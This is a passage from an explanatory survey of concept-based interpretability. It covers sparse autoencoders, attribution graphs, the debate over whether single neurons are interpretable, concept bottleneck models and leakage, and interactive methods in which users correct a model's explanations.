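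completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because decoding the concept values and applying g is one of the functions that the completeness error ranges over. The second follows from applying the Lipschitz condition to each input. With L = 2 and a reconstruction error of 0.05, the fidelity error is at most 0.10, so the completeness error is also at most 0.10.

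These are averages, so the error on a single input can be much larger. If the autoencoder reconstructs 99 out of 100 activations perfectly and is off by 0.5 on the other, the reconstruction error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05. With L = 2, the output for that input could be off by 1.0 without violating the bound.

In practice, the fidelity error is usually well below the bound. Kůr and colleagues tried five kinds of autoencoder on ResNet-50, with 5 to 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it slightly earlier in the network. The reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that had little effect on the output. Training new functions to predict the output from the concept values reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, so the original decoder and output layer already used most of the available information.

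None of this shows that the concepts mean anything to a person. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one for stripes and one for a horse-like shape, and the encoder returns their sum and their difference. The decoder can recover both numbers exactly, so all three errors are zero. But the pictures with the highest sum will look like a confusing mixture to a person, and no word describes the difference. The proof uses only distances between activations and between outputs, so any reversible scrambling of the concepts passes. Kůr and colleagues therefore leave meaning to separate tests.

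### Sparse autoencoders for language models

A language model has to handle a huge number of topics, names and grammatical patterns, and many researchers have concluded that it represents more concepts than it has neurons. On this view, called *superposition*, unrelated concepts share neurons and rarely interfere because few are present at once. A single neuron would then be *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

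A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate the concepts by using a dictionary larger than the layer and letting only a few entries be active at a time. Researchers call the entries *features*. The encoder and decoder are

vᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · z + βᵢ)

ẑ = Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ + b

where wᵢ and βᵢ determine when feature i is active, uᵢ is the direction that it adds to the rebuilt activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

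‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σᵢ vᵢ

with the directions uᵢ held to a fixed length. The second term is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) equals 0.6 of the first direction plus 0.8 of the second, or 1 of the third. Both rebuild it perfectly, but the values add up to 1.4 for the first description and 1 for the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. If that direction represents "Hebrew text", the autoencoder has found a concept that neither neuron represents alone.

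In 2023, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break down a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Some were specific to DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. A human rater scored the features as much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

### Tracing how features affect each other

A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from a question to an answer. Anthropic's 2025 study, which found the step through Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", traced this path with *attribution graphs*. Each node represents an active feature, an input word or a possible output, and each edge represents a direct effect of one node on another.

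The features came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads the activation before a block of neurons and predicts what that block and later ones will add. For one prompt, the researchers held fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. This makes the direct effects between features linear, so the effect of feature s on feature t is simply

effect(s → t) = aₛ × wₛₜ

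where aₛ is the value of s and wₛₜ is the change in t's input for each unit of s. The effects on t add up to its total input, apart from a constant. Error nodes stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The researchers then removed weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated a group for Texas, and the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the two groups strengthened features that promote "Austin". Dallas also had a weaker direct connection to Austin, so the model partly reasoned in two steps and partly used a shortcut.

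The graph describes an approximation of the model, so the researchers tested it on the model itself. Suppressing the Texas features weakened the features for "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". Swapping in features for other places also worked, and those for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", though features for places that aren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly. These effects show that the place features help determine the answer rather than merely accompany it.

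The researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. The method also holds attention fixed, so the graphs can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which is sometimes the main question.

### Unstable, missing and mislabelled features

The concepts a program finds depend on the program as well as the model. Two sparse autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn noticeably different features from the same activations. Factorisation has a similar problem because, as Fel and colleagues note, more than one pair of matrices U and W can usually fit the data. Retraining the dictionary may therefore change the concepts in an explanation even though the model hasn't changed. Features that recur across several runs are safer to rely on, but checking for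 them multiplies the computation needed.

A dictionary can also miss concepts. It is trained to reconstruct typical activations, and a concept that appears in one input out of 100,000 hardly affects the average error, even though it may determine the output when it does appear. Models that describe activations in free text don't have a fixed dictionary, but they can go wrong in other ways. Better scores on the training objective don't reliably indicate a better dictionary. Kůr and colleagues cite the benchmark SAEBench, where gains on such indirect measures often didn't make sparse autoencoders more useful in practice.

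Even a real and stable feature can get the wrong label. People and automatic labelling tools usually guess the label from the inputs that activate the feature most, and these inputs may share something more obvious than the property that matters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), gives an example from the language model Llama 3.1. One neuron promotes the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron's automatic label describes only what activates it and doesn't mention the name "John".

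### Whether single neurons are already concepts

Judged only by its inputs, the John neuron appears to mix computer security with the Bible, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. Several researchers argued in late 2026 that many supposedly polysemantic neurons are like this. If they are right, researchers could often use neurons as the concepts instead of learning a dictionary. The reconstruction error would then be zero, and the concepts couldn't change between runs of a discovery program.

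In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find that evidence in 2019. In the image network InceptionV1, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The researchers concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example.

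InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features that help deep layers learn, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, single neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things.

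For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a *pole*. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that look mixed apparently began with one use and gained neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

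The essay describes itself as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, Cammarata now thinks that a neuron that responds to both cars and cats detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The neuron then has one job, but only if "V shape" counts as a concept. The same summary mentions objections from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

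Shone and Dunlap provide more direct evidence. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

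A neuron may still have different meanings on different occasions, so a label has to work across contexts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested neuron descriptions by using them to make predictions. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then wrote a description of it. Given the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using this second model's word-by-word predictions of strong activations could also undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

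Random text is a fairly easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. The second test is harder, because a merely plausible description wouldn't restore the model's performance. But the second test covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

They also found that only a few neurons matter at a time. When the model kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer tested, about 8%, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models and often found that a much higher share of neurons was needed for each word or word fragment. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

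Neurons are nevertheless useful without further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. But a clear label on every neuron isn't enough to explain a single answer, because people want a few causes and a large model may use thousands of neurons for one word.

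## Models built to predict through named concepts

Researchers can choose concepts first and train a network to predict through them, rather than search a trained network for its concepts. A *concept bottleneck model* estimates a list of named concepts from the input, then computes its output from those estimates alone. If this works as intended, the concepts that explain the output are the ones the model used to compute it, and a person who spots a wrong estimate can correct it and get a new output. In practice, the estimates often carry information beyond the named concepts.

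### Two stages and three ways to train them

Early models of this kind were less accurate than ordinary neural networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by giving one layer of an ordinary network exactly one unit per concept. The model is f(x) = g(h(x)), where the *concept stage* h turns the input into concept values and the *output stage* g turns those values into the output.

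Each training example needs an input x, a label y for the output, and a label cⱼ for every concept. The training loss is

L(g(h(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(hⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term is the error in the output, the sum is the error in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the stages:

- *Joint* training minimises the whole loss at once. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network, and its units can stand for anything.
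- *Sequential* training fits the concept stage to the concept labels, then fits the output stage to the values that the concept stage produces.
- *Independent* training fits the output stage to the true concept labels, so it receives the concept stage's estimates only when the model is in use.

Errors in the output change the concept stage only in joint training. This can raise accuracy, but it also pushes the concept values to carry any information that helps the output stage, even if that information isn't part of the concept.

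### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the models on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. The X-ray models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The bird models distinguished 200 species using 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wing is black.

| Training | Typical error in X-ray grade | Accuracy on birds |
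|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on X-rays, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, it raised the error by at least 2.4 percentage points. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear classifiers fitted to an ordinary network's activations, as in TCAV. They also made fewer errors than the ordinary network when the researchers pasted the birds onto misleading backgrounds, with an error of 48% for the joint model and 63% for the ordinary network.

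To simulate an expert's corrections, the researchers replaced the models' concept values with the true ones. Correcting just two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, though a large improvement required correcting several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours. Independent models gained the most, because their output stage had learned from true values. But in a joint X-ray model with a very small λ, corrections made the grades slightly less accurate.

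No real experts took part, and the bird test assumed that experts never make mistakes. The accuracy figures are also out of date. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% on the same bird collection. On 100 classes of everyday pictures, its best bottleneck reached 96.1%, compared with 96.6% for a linear classifier that used the same image network without concepts. Low accuracy is therefore no longer the main objection to bottlenecks, but high accuracy can be a sign that a model isn't relying on its concepts.

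### Leakage

Suppose two species of sparrow both have striped wings, so the true value of "wing is striped" is 1 for both. The concept stage gives 0.91 for every bird of species A and 0.94 for every bird of species B, perhaps because their beaks differ. An output stage that checks whether the value is above 0.925 can tell the species apart perfectly. Its explanation will be based on stripes, although the species don't differ in their stripes. This is *leakage*, in which a concept's value carries information that isn't part of the concept's meaning.

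*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage about the output as occurring when the model's value for a concept gives more information about the correct label than the true value does. In the sparrow example, the true value gives 0 bits about the species and the model's value gives 1 bit. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts. For the sparrows, this is 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points.

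Leakage can cause an accurate correction to make the model's answer wrong. If a user confirms that a bird of species A has striped wings and sets the value to 1, the value is now above 0.925, so the model changes its answer to species B.

In 2021, two teams showed that a model's concept values can contain information beyond the named concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. The joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, whichever concept they used. Predictors given the same concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, so the joint models' values must have contained other information about the grade. The errors of sequential and independent models were much closer to those of the predictors given true values.

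*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed with handwritten digits that sequential training doesn't prevent leakage either. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore always false, and a model given only their true values could do no better than guess. The trained model was right 69% of the time. Its estimated probability that a picture shows a 4 depends on how much the picture resembles a 4, and this varies among the other digits in ways that help to separate odd from even.

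Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the model had to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. Its score was how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The true values of the two concepts allow a score of at most 0.875, but the jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't stop the leakage, because the unit didn't reliably learn that concept and the named units still carried information about each other.

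### What it costs to block leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before the output stage. Both sparrows then have the value 1, and the model can no longer tell them apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on tasks with deliberately uninformative concepts, and accuracy fell to nearly 50%, as it should. But rounding doesn't fully solve the problem, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount about the digit images.

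*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training loss, which requires each value to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. The paper adds a penalty for anything the value reveals about the input beyond the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the value towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, so the two sparrows would end up with nearly the same value.

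A model with no leakage can't be more accurate than its list of concepts allows, and most lists are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify birds using only 22 concepts. An independent bottleneck, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A *hybrid* model, which also passed 500 unlabelled numbers to the output stage, identified 73.3%. Few users would accept such a loss of accuracy for a purer explanation, so Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

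### Concept embeddings

*Concept embedding models*, introduced in 2022, are a compromise. They represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. From the input, the model computes one vector v⁺ for "present", another vector v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The output stage receives

p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

To correct the concept, a user sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Because both vectors depend on the input, they can contain details such as the shape of the sparrow's beak. A correction can change the model's prediction about stripes without deleting those details.

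Kůr and colleagues treat the ordinary bottleneck as a special case in which each vector is a single number between 0 and 1. Under their definition, the most accurate bird model from 2020 was already an embedding model, because its output stage received unbounded scores instead of probabilities. When Koh and colleagues used probabilities, the joint model's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.6%, but corrections worked better.

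Embeddings make the explanation incomplete, because a user sees "striped: 0.94" while the output stage receives a whole vector whose other contents have no names. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with the same short list of concepts can't explain the rest of the task either, and is less accurate.

On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information covers what the named concepts miss and the information about each named concept stays in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's error after every concept has been corrected. The hybrid model with 73.3% accuracy was trained this way. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also in the leak-free model's top five. Two leak-free models trained from different starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid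 model without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the leak-free one. The extra term evidently made the model use the named concepts more as a leak-free model does, but the comparison doesn't measure what the 500 unnamed numbers contribute.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that these conditions don't make corrections safe. A model can meet one condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to meeting the other, yet a correction can still increase its expected error by any amount. The output stage may have learned how the concept estimates, including their errors, occur together with the unnamed numbers. A correction changes the estimates but not the unnamed numbers, which can create a combination that never occurred in training.

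They then tested hybrid bird models with 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91% of the orders, the model did worse at some point than it had with no corrections, which matters because few users will check all 50 concepts. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss. This reduced the share of such orders to 51% and made the remaining harm very small, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

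### Right outputs from the wrong concepts

A model can also attach the wrong meaning to a concept and still get every output right. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. Suppose a warehouse sets aside any parcel that is heavy or fragile. A model has one unit named "heavy", one named "fragile", and a fixed rule that sets the parcel aside if either unit is 1. The training data contain only the final decisions.

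If the "heavy" unit detects fragile parcels and the "fragile" unit detects heavy ones, every decision is still correct, because "heavy or fragile" means the same as "fragile or heavy". More decisions of the same kind will never reveal the swap. It causes errors once the warehouse uses the concepts for something else. For example, if the warehouse uses the "heavy" unit to decide which parcels need two people to carry them, it will send two people to the fragile parcels instead.

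Swapping is only one of the possible mistakes. There are four kinds of parcel: neither heavy nor fragile, only heavy, only fragile, and both. To get every decision right, the model must assign (0, 0) to parcels that are neither heavy nor fragile, but it can assign (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) to each of the other three kinds. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning the concepts give perfect decisions, and only one of them is correct.

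Concept labels remove the ambiguity. If the model treats parcels of the same kind alike, one labelled parcel that is heavy but not fragile rules out the swap and leaves 9 of the 27 possibilities. A labelled example of each of the three kinds leaves only the correct one. A second task can also help. If the "heavy" unit alone must also predict which parcels need two carriers, 4 possibilities remain. In all 4, the model identifies heavy parcels correctly but may still be wrong about which of them are fragile.

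The labels also have to distinguish a concept from things that usually occur with it. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, based on a majority vote. A concept stage could therefore satisfy all the labels by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, without using the wing to judge its pattern. Margeloiu and colleagues found heatmaps consistent with this shortcut, although heatmaps are weak evidence. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" didn't highlight the leg.

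### Concepts and labels from machines

Labelling 112 concepts by hand in 11,788 photographs would take 1.3 million judgments. Many newer bottleneck models avoid this work. A language model proposes concepts from the class names, and the human labels are replaced by scores from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which rates how well each picture matches each concept.

Tapli and colleagues found that many such models would work equally well with meaningless concepts. The concept stage often multiplies the activation z by a matrix A, and the output stage multiplies the result by a matrix B. The output is then B(Az) = (BA)z, which is a linear classifier on the original activation. If A mixes the numbers in z reversibly, B can undo the mixing, so the names of the concepts make no difference. On the 100 classes of everyday pictures, linear bottlenecks were over 85% accurate even when their concepts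 were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

Adding a nonlinear step to the concept stage made the choice of concepts matter. Accuracy was then about 25 points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts, though still far above the 1% expected from guessing. The nonlinear model reached 82.3% with relevant concepts, compared with 91.3% for a classifier that used the activations directly. Training the bottleneck to imitate that classifier raised its accuracy to 85.5%, but Tapli and colleagues warn that whether this brings leakage back still needs checking.

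They also propose a way to check a list of concepts before training. For each picture, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores and measure how evenly those scores are spread. The maximum, about 4.61, occurs when all 100 scores are equal. On the everyday pictures, relevant concepts averaged 3.66 and Roman law terms 4.50. On birds, the attributes that people had chosen averaged 4.31 and Roman law terms 4.49, a much smaller gap. The vision-language model apparently did not clearly distinguish the attributes of a particular bird, although the measure shows only how selective the scores are, not whether they are correct.

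### Tests with known concepts

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they knew every true concept value. The models had to sort pictures of robots into two types according to features such as foot shape. An ordinary network was 88% accurate. The table shows the accuracy of two kinds of concept model before and after the researchers replaced uncertain concept values with the true ones.

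| Source of the concepts | Standard bottleneck: before → after | Concept embeddings: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that defines the types | 84.5% → 92.0% | 84.2% → 89.2% |
| A list based on the training robots | 77.6% → 85.7% | 85.8% → 87.6% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% → 53.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% → 64.1% | 85.3% → 85.2% |

With the right concepts and true labels, corrections made the standard bottleneck outperform the ordinary network, and correcting at most one concept per robot gave nearly all of the gain. The list based on the training robots left out four of the ten foot shapes, so no concept described the feet of 40% of the test robots, and even perfect corrections couldn't compensate. The concept embeddings contained the missing information, which a new classifier could recover with 99% accuracy, but the model's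 own output stage had not learned to use it.

With CLIP's labels, perfect corrections left the standard bottleneck barely better than guessing. Rounding the model's own estimates to yes or no reduced accuracy by a similar amount, even though it doesn't change any of the model's answers about the concepts. The output stage had evidently relied on detail leaked through the unrounded estimates. The embedding models lost almost no accuracy, but for them the procedure for choosing what to correct selected only about 5% of the robots.

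The researchers also let a language model make the corrections. It was right about roughly 80% of the concepts, the same as a simulated human expert. But across the first two rows of the table, the expert's corrections gave the standard bottleneck 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's gave only 11%. With the concepts from the rule itself, the language model's corrections slightly lowered the bottleneck's accuracy. Most of its mistakes were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The average accuracy of machine-made labels can therefore be misleading if the errors fall on the concepts that matter most.

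Bottlenecks did much better at checking Sudoku boards, where a board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. The models could leave uncertain boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. The standard bottleneck decided 80% of the boards by itself, and the ordinary network only 3%. Breaking the task into 27 simpler checks probably explains the gap, so similar gains are plausible for checking forms but less so for recognising birds.

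Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some systems built on language models have the same two-stage design. In a *typed decision model*, a developer writes a fixed set of questions, a language model answers each with a probability for every option, and a rule turns the answers into a decision. For example, a bank's software agent might make a payment only if the answers to "Is the payee new?" and "Is the amount unusual for this customer?" are both no. If a person writes the rule, the output stage isn't trained, so it can't learn to exploit small differences in probability, such as between 0.91 and 0.94. The decision still depends on whether the language model answers correctly and applies "unusual" as the developer intended.

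## Letting users question and correct a model's concepts

When a user corrects a concept value in a bottleneck model, the correction changes only the output for that input, and the model can make the same mistake on the next one. *Explanatory interactive learning* also trains the model on the correction. Users can then object to a wrong reason even when the output is right, which they can't do by correcting labels.

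### A loop of explanations and corrections

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model for prioritising pneumonia patients. It learned from past cases that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had received better care from the start. More records of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake. A doctor who saw that the model treated asthma as a good sign could have rejected that reason at once.

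Explanatory interactive learning allows for such objections in a loop:

1. The model predicts an output for an example and explains it.
2. The user checks both, and can correct the output, the explanation or both.
3. A program turns the correction into new training data or an extra term in the training loss.
4. The model trains again, and the loop repeats until the user finds nothing more to correct.

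Teso and colleagues trace the idea to EluciDebug, a program that sorts emails into categories such as work and personal. It lists the words behind each decision and lets the user change their weights. If it files a colleague's message about baseball under work, the user can both relabel the message and raise the weight of a relevant word that the program has ignored. EluciDebug helped people understand the classifier better and adapt it to their needs more quickly.

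Users can edit EluciDebug's weights directly because each weight belongs to a word. A neural network has no single weight for "baseball", so later methods let the user correct the explanation, and training then finds weights that fit the correction.

### Marking irrelevant pixels

Ross and colleagues use gradients as explanations. The user marks input variables that shouldn't matter, and training minimises

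L = classification error + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here Aₙ_d is 1 if the user has marked variable d in example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. Suppose the gradients for three pixels are 0.5, −2 and 1, and the user marks the second pixel as irrelevant. The penalty is λ₁ × (−2)² = 4λ₁, and training can reduce it only by making the output less sensitive to that pixel.

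The method doesn't reward large gradients on relevant pixels, because these gradients can legitimately be small when the model is far from changing its decision. It also penalises the marked pixels instead of deleting them, in case the user's marks are imprecise.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on normal digits.

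The grey square is easy to mark because it has its own pixels. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) gives an example where marking pixels fails. Each digit in the training images had its own colour, and the test images broke this association. A network scored 100% in training and 23% on the test. It classified a 0 in the colour of the nines as a 9, yet the heatmap correctly highlighted the 0. Marking those pixels as irrelevant would rule out the digit's shape along with its colour, and a map of pixels gives the user no way to reject the colour alone.

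### Correcting objects and attributes

Stammer and colleagues built a larger test of this problem, called CLEVR-Hans, from computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. In the version with three classes, the rules are:

- Class 1 scenes contain a large cube and a large cylinder. In training, the large cube is always grey.
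- Class 2 scenes contain a small sphere and a small metal cube. In training, the small sphere is always metal.
- Class 3 scenes contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no misleading pattern.

The grey colour and the metal sphere are *confounders*, properties that accompany a class in the training data but aren't part of its definition. The validation images contain the same confounders, but in the test images the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be rubber. A model that relies on the confounders will therefore do well on the validation images and worse on the test images.

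An ordinary image network did that, scoring 99.6% accuracy in validation and 70.3% on the test. The researchers then simulated a user who marked the relevant objects in every training image, and trained the network to match its heatmaps to the marks. The heatmaps then covered the right objects, but the marks on the large cube still included its grey colour, and test accuracy rose only to 70.8%.

Their alternative is a two-part model. The first finds the objects in a picture and lists their attributes in a table, with one row per object and columns for properties such as "large", "grey" and "cube". The second predicts the class from the table. Integrated gradients then score the cells of the table instead of pixels. If the row for the cube has high scores for "large", "cube" and "grey", the user can remove "grey" and keep the rest. Training penalises the squared difference between the model's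 scores and the corrected ones.

| Model | Three classes: validation | Three classes: test | Seven classes: validation | Seven classes: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Image network, pixels corrected | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Object table | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Object table, attributes corrected | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

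With three classes, using an object table raised test accuracy by 11.4 points, and correcting the attributes raised it by another 9.6 points. Marking pixels did help with seven classes, but the corrected table was still more accurate.

A correction over attributes can also apply to every image at once. The researchers tried the rule that grey should never matter. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy across all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the overall figure is an average over the classes, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The results varied a lot between runs, but a rule that improves accuracy on one class can evidently reduce it on others.

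The user in this experiment was simulated and knew the true class rules, and the first part of the model had learned to recognise the attributes from labelled scenes. When the researchers supplied a perfect table, the corrected model's test accuracy was nearly perfect, so most of its remaining errors came from misread objects. The experiment is good evidence that corrections work when the model already has the right concepts and the user knows the answer.

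### Correcting concepts the model has learned

A *part-prototype network* doesn't need a fixed vocabulary. It learns concepts in the form of small parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular bird, and classifies a new picture by how closely its regions resemble them. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, describe the calculation. The network computes an activation q for each region of the picture x and compares it with each stored prototype p:

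act(p, x) = max over q of exp(−γ‖p − q‖²)

score of a class = Σⱼ wⱼ × act(pⱼ, x)

The constant γ determines how quickly the match weakens with distance. With γ = 1, a region at a squared distance of 0.1 from the "head" prototype gives an activation of 0.90, and one at a squared distance of 2 gives only 0.14. If the best match is 0.90 and the prototype's weight is 2, the prototype adds 1.8 to the score. During training, the network regularly replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a training picture of the same class, so a user can always look at an example of it.

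If a prototype turns out to be a patch of sky, the obvious remedy is to delete it. But the network may learn the sky again with another prototype. Freezing the others prevents this, but they may be too poor to classify the pictures without the sky. The paper's method, ProtoPDebug, therefore records what the network should avoid:

1. For each prototype, the user looks at the training pictures that activate it most.
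2. If the highlighted patch is a confounder, the program adds it to a list of forbidden concepts, either for one class or for all. Snow, for example, may be relevant to "winter" but not to "wolf".
3. If the patch is particularly good, the program can add it to a list of valid concepts.
4. The network trains again with a penalty for prototypes that resemble forbidden patches and a reward for those that resemble valid ones, and the user inspects the new prototypes.

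For v classes, the penalty for forbidden patches is

(1/v) Σ_y max act(p, f)

where the maximum covers every prototype p of class y and every patch f forbidden for that class. It therefore always targets the closest resemblance that remains.

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested the method on five bird species, after adding coloured squares to the training pictures of three of them. With one correction per square, three in total, the network matched one trained on clean pictures. A rival method that uses pixel masks did not improve with three masks, and still performed worse with a mask for every training picture, roughly 200 in all. However, the corrected network sometimes relied on water in the background, which the corrections had not ruled out.

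They then ran an online experiment with members of the public, using five bird species whose natural backgrounds were especially misleading. In each round, ten new participants judged whether highlighted patches covered part of the bird or only the background. The program treated a patch as a confounder if at least 80% of the participants chose background. The first prototypes included branches and sky. After the first corrections, the network began to use the sea for one species. After two rounds, the participants accepted every prototype.

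The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. This score combines the share of a species' birds that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species. The score rose from 0.67 to 0.93 for one species but only from 0.51 to 0.52 for another. The prototypes also focused much more on the birds.

For chest X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, the researchers gave the feedback themselves, and F1 on the test set rose from 0.26 to 0.54. That is a large improvement, but the corrected network is still a poor basis for diagnosis.

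### Effort, errors and trust

Participants in the bird experiment needed about six seconds per picture and agreed with each other 96% of the time. Such corrections are quick to make, and a majority vote removes many individual errors. But telling a bird from its background is easy, so the agreement rate doesn't show how well people would judge subtler concepts. It also doesn't show how many wrong corrections a network can tolerate. Bontempelli and colleagues warn that malicious users could corrupt a model and recommend restricting access to trusted users.

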